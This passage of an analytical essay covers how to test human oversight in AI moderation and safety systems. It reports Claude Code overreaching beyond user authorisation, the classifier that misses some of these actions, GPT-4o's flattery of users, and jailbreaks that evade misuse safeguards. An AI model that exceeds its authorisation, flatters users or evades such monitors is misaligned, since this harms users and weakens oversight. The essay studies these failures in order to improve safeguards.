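According to the cover letter, OpenAI records warnings in the category for suspending a service, and one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. The number of recorded suspensions is therefore higher than the number of people OpenAI cut off.

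YouTube's figures show why accuracy can't replace recall. If a share *p* of the items are violations, *r* is recall and *v* is precision, then

1 − accuracy = *p*(1 − *r*) + *pr*(1 − *v*)/*v*.

The first term is the missed violations and the second is the false alarms. With YouTube's figures, *p* is about 1.1%, so a screen that flagged nothing would also have an accuracy of 98.9%. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, even though its systems miss nearly half of all violations.

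YouTube's recall is so low that the company may have defined it unusually, perhaps by counting only content that software removed without human involvement. Google says automated systems first detect the vast majority of the content YouTube acts on. That could be true even if recall were poor, because the content YouTube acts on excludes violations that nobody found. TikTok's accuracy also seems to depend on the definition. TikTok (2025) announced 99.2% for the first half of 2025 but reported 91.8% for the second half in its harmonised report.

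Google's spam figure measures precision but not recall, so even at 99% precision, its filters might catch only a tenth of all spam. The safety reports on OpenAI's recent models had the opposite gap, giving recall without precision.

The accuracy figure for Google Maps is a better model for AI companies because Google explains its method. People checked a random sample of users' contributions, and Google counted how often the automated system had decided correctly. Google gives 95% intervals and separate results for 26 languages, from 72% in Maltese to 94% in Norwegian. The intervals are about as wide as expected from samples of roughly 140 contributions per language, so a company could produce such a table with a few thousand human labels. However, a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether the mistakes are missed violations or wrongful removals.

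YouTube has reviewers judge a sample of views to estimate what share go to videos that break its rules. The estimate for the second quarter of 2025 was 0.14 to 0.15%. An AI company could use the same method to estimate and publish the share of its assistant's answers that break the company's rules.

These reports are also unreliable about whether a person made a decision. Trujillo and colleagues compared them with the EU's public database, where platforms must record each moderation decision. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X recorded almost every decision as made without automation, although it made nearly all of them on the day the content appeared. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* lists the transparency duties among the areas where auditors repeatedly found problems.

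### Ben Green's objection

Even accurate records of human involvement wouldn't show that it helps. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the public policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend such oversight. He argues that most of them depend on people being able to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, when research shows that they usually can't. The experiments on automation bias and on people working with software give his argument considerable support.

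Green also argues that the requirement can make matters worse. An agency that might have rejected a flawed algorithm can adopt it on the grounds that a person will catch the errors. When an error gets through, the blame falls on the employee who approved the decision instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that built it. Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

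Green was writing about governments, where an official often sees the algorithm's advice on every case. A reviewer handling a complaint under the DSA is in a better position because the user may have supplied context that the automated screen lacked, such as a novelist's explanation that a violent message was dialogue. His point about correction therefore applies less strongly to complaints than to a queue of flags that a reviewer clears at 2.4 minutes each.

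His point about false reassurance applies more directly to AI companies. A statement that human oversight supplements the software sounds comforting, but without error rates nobody outside the company can tell whether the reviewers correct anything. The DSA is partly responsible, because it requires error indicators for automated moderation but none for human reviewers. The closest measure it requires is the number of decisions a company reverses after complaints. Google likewise assumes that its human checkers are right when it calculates the accuracy of Maps.

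The main reply to Green is that a reviewer has other jobs besides correcting errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, lists several, including justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects and taking responsibility for it. A banned user may want someone to consider her explanation and answer it, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. Unlike a classifier, a named manager who has to sign a refusal to call the police can be questioned about it later.

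This reply is persuasive for bans and police reports, but it doesn't justify every kind of review. Software can also write a statement of reasons, often more clearly than a hurried reviewer. A reviewer who lacks the time to read an explanation or the power to reverse a ban does little for the user except delay the outcome. Human responsibility also means little if the only person held responsible is a contractor with a daily quota.

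To extend the first part of his argument to AI products, Green would need evidence that reviewers leave about as many errors in the cases they handle as the software would alone. His claim that human review legitimises flawed systems needs evidence that experiments on reviewers' mistakes can't provide, for example that companies release less accurate screening software, or ban users more readily, once they can point to a human appeal.

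Defenders of human review would need to show that users understand the reasons they are given, that valid appeals succeed more often than invalid ones, and that complaints lead companies to change their automated screening and rules. They would also need to compare human review with a well-designed automated appeal. If users found the two equally fair and easy to contest, the case for human review would depend mostly on accuracy and on who is accountable for mistakes.

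## Testing whether human judgement is in the right place

A company that assigns reviewers to one part of its process is predicting that results would be worse if it moved or removed them. That prediction can be wrong. In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people working with software did worse on average than the people or the software alone, whichever was better. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper about deploying AI agents in companies, therefore treats the success rate of human review as something to measure, or at least to state as an assumption.

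Before any test, the company has to choose what counts as a better result, such as fewer missed violations and fewer wrongful penalties. The rate at which reviewers overrule the software is a poor measure, because overruling correct verdicts also raises it.

### Recording verdicts without acting on them

The cheapest test is a shadow deployment, which Anthropic used to measure how many exchanges its new classifiers would refuse. To test a human step, the company has software record a verdict on every case that reviewers decide, without showing them the verdicts. If the software and the reviewers agree on 97% of spam cases, replacing the reviewers would change at most 3% of those decisions. If they agree on only 70% of self-harm cases, the reviewers may be making many decisions better or many worse. Specialists can find out which by judging only the cases where the two disagree.

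Human review can improve results even when the AI is more accurate overall. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared an AI rater with people on the same examples. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the people 75.1%. But on the examples where the AI had low confidence, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Sending just those examples to people gave better results than using the AI alone.

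A shadow deployment can't show how reviewers would behave if they saw the software's verdict, or how users would respond to its decisions. It also gives no information about cases that never reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper about AI in public services, points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, as well as on the reviewers' competence.

### Planting cases at the start of the process

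Planted cases can also test every stage at once if staff send them from test accounts as ordinary chats. Suppose staff plant 1,000 violations. At the error rates in the worked example, the screen would flag 900, the second stage would keep 855 and reviewers would confirm about 770. If the company acts on only 500, staff can trace the remaining roughly 270. They may find that those cases expired in a queue, a fault that separate tests of the screen and the reviewers would miss.

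Outsiders such as CCDH can run a cruder version by sending reports, but only the company can trace what happened to them.

Staff should also plant harmless cases that look suspicious, because a system that penalised everyone would catch every planted violation. Staff can test whether the reviewers help by running the same cases with and without human review. The main limit of planted cases is that they can cover only the kinds of harm people have thought of.

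### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic used a planted case to test a human review step it had long relied on. Claude Code, its coding tool, runs commands on a user's computer and originally asked the user for approval before running them or changing files, which made the user the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of these prompts and that many stopped paying close attention. The approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because a careful user would also approve 93% of prompts if 93% were safe.

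The company built auto mode, in which a classifier takes over many of the approvals. Edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. For the rest, a language model quickly approves or blocks each action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, it reviews that action again, reasoning step by step. It sees the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't persuade it to approve something.

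| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Number of actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The reasoning step removes most of the false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 overreaching actions, in which Claude tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. This gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 30% for its miss rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

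A miss rate of 17% is an improvement for users who had turned off the prompts. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. It had not yet measured how many users were that careful.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August, reports such a measurement. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them what the study was about. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier judged the same commands. The published counts give this table:

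| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Keeping the human prompt as a second check would have added little, since testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Testers might do better with fewer prompts, because they caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even at 17%, they would have caught only about 20 of the 116.

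The experiment probably overstates the classifier's advantage. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The planted command was also unrelated to their task, which makes it easier for a classifier to recognise than real overreach. These differences probably don't explain a gap of 75 percentage points, at least for the average user, but an expert protecting her own company's database might still beat the classifier.

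Auto mode became the starting mode on several plans in August, and by November for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Claude Code still returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Human review may be more useful earlier in a task, when Claude proposes a plan. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its individual actions. A user may reject a plan only because she prefers another approach, so this doesn't show that users notice dangerous plans. Anthropic could test whether they do by planting dangerous plans and counting how many users reject.

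### Assigning real cases at random

Planted cases have known answers but may differ from real ones. To compare people and software on real cases, a company can assign each case to one or the other at random. Otherwise the comparison is unfair, because a good cascade sends people the harder cases.

Suppose a provider randomly divides 3,000 flagged cases into three groups of 1,000. Software alone decides one group, reviewers decide the second without seeing the software's decision, and other reviewers decide the third after seeing it. Each group contains 460 violations and 540 harmless cases, about the same mix as the review queue in the worked example. Specialists then judge every case without knowing which group it came from. As before, a missed violation costs $100, a wrongful penalty $20 and a review $1.

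| | Software alone | Person alone | Person with software's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed violations | 60 | 46 | 36 |
| Harmless users penalised | 70 | 27 | 49 |
| All errors | 130 | 73 | 85 |
| Cost of errors | $7,400 | $5,140 | $4,580 |
| Cost of reviews | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total cost | $7,400 | $6,140 | $5,580 |

People alone made 57 fewer errors than the software, a difference of 5.7 percentage points. Its 95% interval is

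5.7 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.130 × 0.870/1,000 + 0.073 × 0.927/1,000),

or about 3.1 to 8.3 points. The reviewers almost certainly make fewer errors than the software, but it's less certain that they are worth their cost. They save $1.26 per case, with an interval from a loss of $0.72 to a saving of $3.24. The interval is wide because a few expensive misses account for most of the cost. The provider would need about 5,000 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a saving of this size.

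Showing reviewers the software's verdict led to more errors but a lower total cost, because they missed fewer violations. If a wrongful penalty cost more than about $45, reviewers working alone would be cheaper. The differences in errors and total cost are both small enough to be due to chance.

These intervals also treat all 1,000 decisions in a group as independent, although a strict reviewer is strict on all her cases. If ten reviewers each decide 100 cases and errors by the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.02, the 1,000 decisions provide only about as much information as 340 independent ones. With 100 reviewers deciding ten cases each, that figure rises to about 850, so the provider should spread the trial over as many reviewers as it can.

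### Reviewers change during a trial

A short trial may not predict what reviewers will do after several months. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) split the overall effect of the software's advice into two parts that add together: the effect of seeing it for the first time and the effect of getting used to it. Suppose reviewers make 10 fewer errors per 1,000 cases when they first get the advice, but later stop checking it and make 25 more per 1,000 than when they first got it. In the long run, the advice adds 15 errors per 1,000 cases, although a one-week trial would have shown a benefit.

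Many trials randomise individual cases, so that the same person gets the software's advice on some and not on others. This biases the result if advice on one case affects how she decides the next. Only 51 of the 274 trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with such changes in behaviour. They recommend randomising the reviewers instead, so that some always get the advice, some never do, and others start or stop at different dates. Those who stop show whether people have lost skill by relying on the software. But this design gives less precise estimates, so a small review team may not get a clear answer.

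### Outcomes that nobody can observe

In the example with 3,000 cases, specialists could judge whether each message broke the rules, but not whether a banned user would have attacked someone, because the ban may have changed what the user did next. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Judges who set bail face the same difficulty, since nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines almost 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly chosen set of hearings, the judge saw a recommendation from risk assessment software. The paper shows that random assignment lets researchers estimate how much the advice changes the error rate, even when the error rate itself is unknown.

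The judge agreed with the software about 6 percentage points more often when the recommendation was visible, but made no fewer errors. The software never decided a case, but the researchers could estimate a range for how well it would have done alone. It would have made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who didn't need it.

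The same method would suit threats of violence. A company can record what the software would have decided while people make every decision, because it should not leave credible threats to software just to test it.

A trial is more convincing if its outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the case. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported screening with the usual reading by two radiologists. It counted the cancers found between screenings, which would appear regardless of the readers' judgement. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that nearly 106,000 women took part, and that the rates of these cancers were 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. Radiologists did less reading in the AI-supported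 group, so the trial directly tested whether some human work was unnecessary.

An AI company has few outcome measures as good as this. It could count later reports from victims, or further violations on accounts that reviewers had cleared, but both counts would miss most of the harm.

### Re-reviewing closed cases and replaying incidents

Randomly re-reviewing closed cases, as described for bans, shows how often the final decision was wrong, but not whether a different arrangement would have done better. Anthropic had a model re-grade coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the planted commands.

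A company can compare people and software more fairly by re-reviewing cases near the threshold for human review. If people review every case with an estimated 2% or higher chance of error, cases at 2.1% and 1.9% should be almost equally difficult, even though people decided the first group and software decided the second. This comparison shows whether the threshold should move a little, but it provides no evidence about cases far from it.

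Replaying a past incident tests whether a new rule would have changed the decision. OpenAI has said that under its revised criteria it would refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police. A good test would give the June 2025 file to reviewers who don't recognise it, mixed with 50 similar files from users who harmed nobody. If the reviewers reported the Tumbler Ridge user and 30 of the harmless users, the new rule would look much less impressive. But famous cases are hard to disguise, and a single incident can't provide an error rate.

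Staff may also fix only the incident they know about. To guard against this when testing auto mode, the AI safety startup Apollo Research showed Anthropic some successful attacks and kept others secret, then tested the improved classifier on the secret ones. The improved classifier caught about half of the secret attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. A company can do the same by withholding some past incidents from the people who write the new rules.

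### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Releasing a model affects every user at once, so a little human judgement at that stage can matter more than thousands of individual reviews. In one well-documented case, OpenAI overrode that judgement when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

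OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to go with the test results over their impressions and released the model.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

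Two accounts agree that people noticed a problem the measurements had missed, but they differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, summarising reporting by The New York Times, says the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. It also says the version had become the favourite because users returned to it more often.

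Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating personality, deception, reliability and hallucination as possible reasons to stop a release, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even if A/B tests looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned an early testing phase for volunteers in some cases, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It did not say who would have the authority to stop a release, which matters because the testers had raised concerns about this one but could not stop it.

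A single correct warning doesn't show that testers are usually right. The newsletter Interconnects notes that odd models are common during development and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one. If testers feel uneasy about every model, their unease doesn't help tell bad models from good ones. OpenAI had released only five major GPT-4o updates in the year before it published its account, too few to measure how often such warnings are correct.

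The case for letting testers delay a release rests mainly on how the harm from a delay compares with the harm from a bad release. If a delay does harm *D* and releasing a seriously faulty model does harm *B*, a delay is worthwhile when the chance that the warning is right is greater than *D*/*B*. If a bad release is 20 times as harmful as a two-week delay, a warning that is right one time in ten easily justifies the delay. This supports letting testers postpone a release until someone has investigated, but not letting them veto it permanently based on a feeling. In April 2025, two weeks would have been enough to write a test for flattery and run it on both versions.

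OpenAI could also test the testers by giving them several models, some deliberately trained to be slightly too agreeable or dishonest, without saying which, and recording how often they noticed. If it did this before each major release, it would know how seriously to take the testers' next warning.

Since then, OpenAI has begun using the replay method that Williams and colleagues tested. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. It would probably have detected a change as widespread as the one in GPT-4o, if someone had chosen to count excessive agreement as a fault. It mostly simulates one answer at a time, so it is less suited to showing how weeks of flattery affect a person.

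### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Separate tests of screens, reviewers and bans don't show how much harm the whole system prevents. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, tried to connect these tests. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Their example is about an imaginary company whose assistant could help an amateur cause large-scale harm, for example by making a dangerous pathogen.

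The argument is based on how much time safeguards add to misuse. The company pays outside testers, called a red team, to get answers to a set of dangerous requests, and records how long they take. When it would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds time to their score, because actual bans would make the results erratic. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

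Let *Q* be the number of useful requests an attacker makes per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. The model assumes

success chance with safeguards after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days = success chance without them after *r*/*Q* days.

For example, an attacker who needs 300 answers and gets 10 a day needs 30 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, he reaches the same chance of success only after 90 days, and many attackers will have given up by then.

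Suppose 100 people a year make a serious attempt, and that 80 of them stop after 30 days and 20 continue for 90. With safeguards, they spend two thirds of their time on evasion. The success rates below are invented.

| | Success within 30 days | Success within 90 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.18 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 1.80 |
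| Assistant with safeguards | 0.1% | 1% | 0.28 |

The assistant adds 1.62 successes a year without safeguards and 0.10 with them. The company multiplies these figures by the average damage per success to get the expected harm, then compares the result with a limit it set in advance.

Safeguards can also fail after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated what happens when a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit because an attack takes months to prepare. The imaginary company promises to fix such a problem, or restrict access, within one month of identifying it, so it appears to have two months to spare.

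That margin depends on how quickly the company learns of the jailbreak. If attackers keep it to themselves for ten weeks, a one-month response ends after about 100 days, which is too late. The company relies on its red team to search continuously to prevent this. The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, but a widely shared one could attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried.

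Bans are a weak point for consumer products. The example assumes identity checks that make a new account hard to get. Without them, a banned user can return in minutes, and ten bans may delay him by an hour instead of several weeks. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account went unnoticed for months.

The model covers amateur attackers who have less than $30,000 and need at least two weeks to cause harm. It leaves out experts and harms that take only a few days, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that fast attacks remain an open problem. This gap is bigger for cyberattacks in late 2026 than when they wrote, because AI agents can now complete in hours work that took a skilled person days. If an attacker can finish over a weekend, a month is far too long to leave a jailbreak open.

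The example uses human judgement mainly in two places. Staff review the most serious incidents and may report the user to the authorities, but the equations contain no term for an arrest, so this work doesn't lower the estimated risk. Experts also estimate how many people will attempt an attack and how long they will persist, and judge whether the dangerous requests are realistic. Much of the argument depends on these expert judgements, which are harder to test than a reviewer's verdict on a chat. The company can at least vary the estimates to see how the risk changes. If doubling the number of attempts takes the estimated risk over the limit, the claim of safety depends on a guess about that number.

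The promise to respond within a month is easier to test. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response before release. A company could have a tester use a new jailbreak from an ordinary account, without warning the staff responsible, and time how long the staff take to notice and fix it. If they take seven weeks, the company should either restrict access sooner or stop claiming it can respond within a month.
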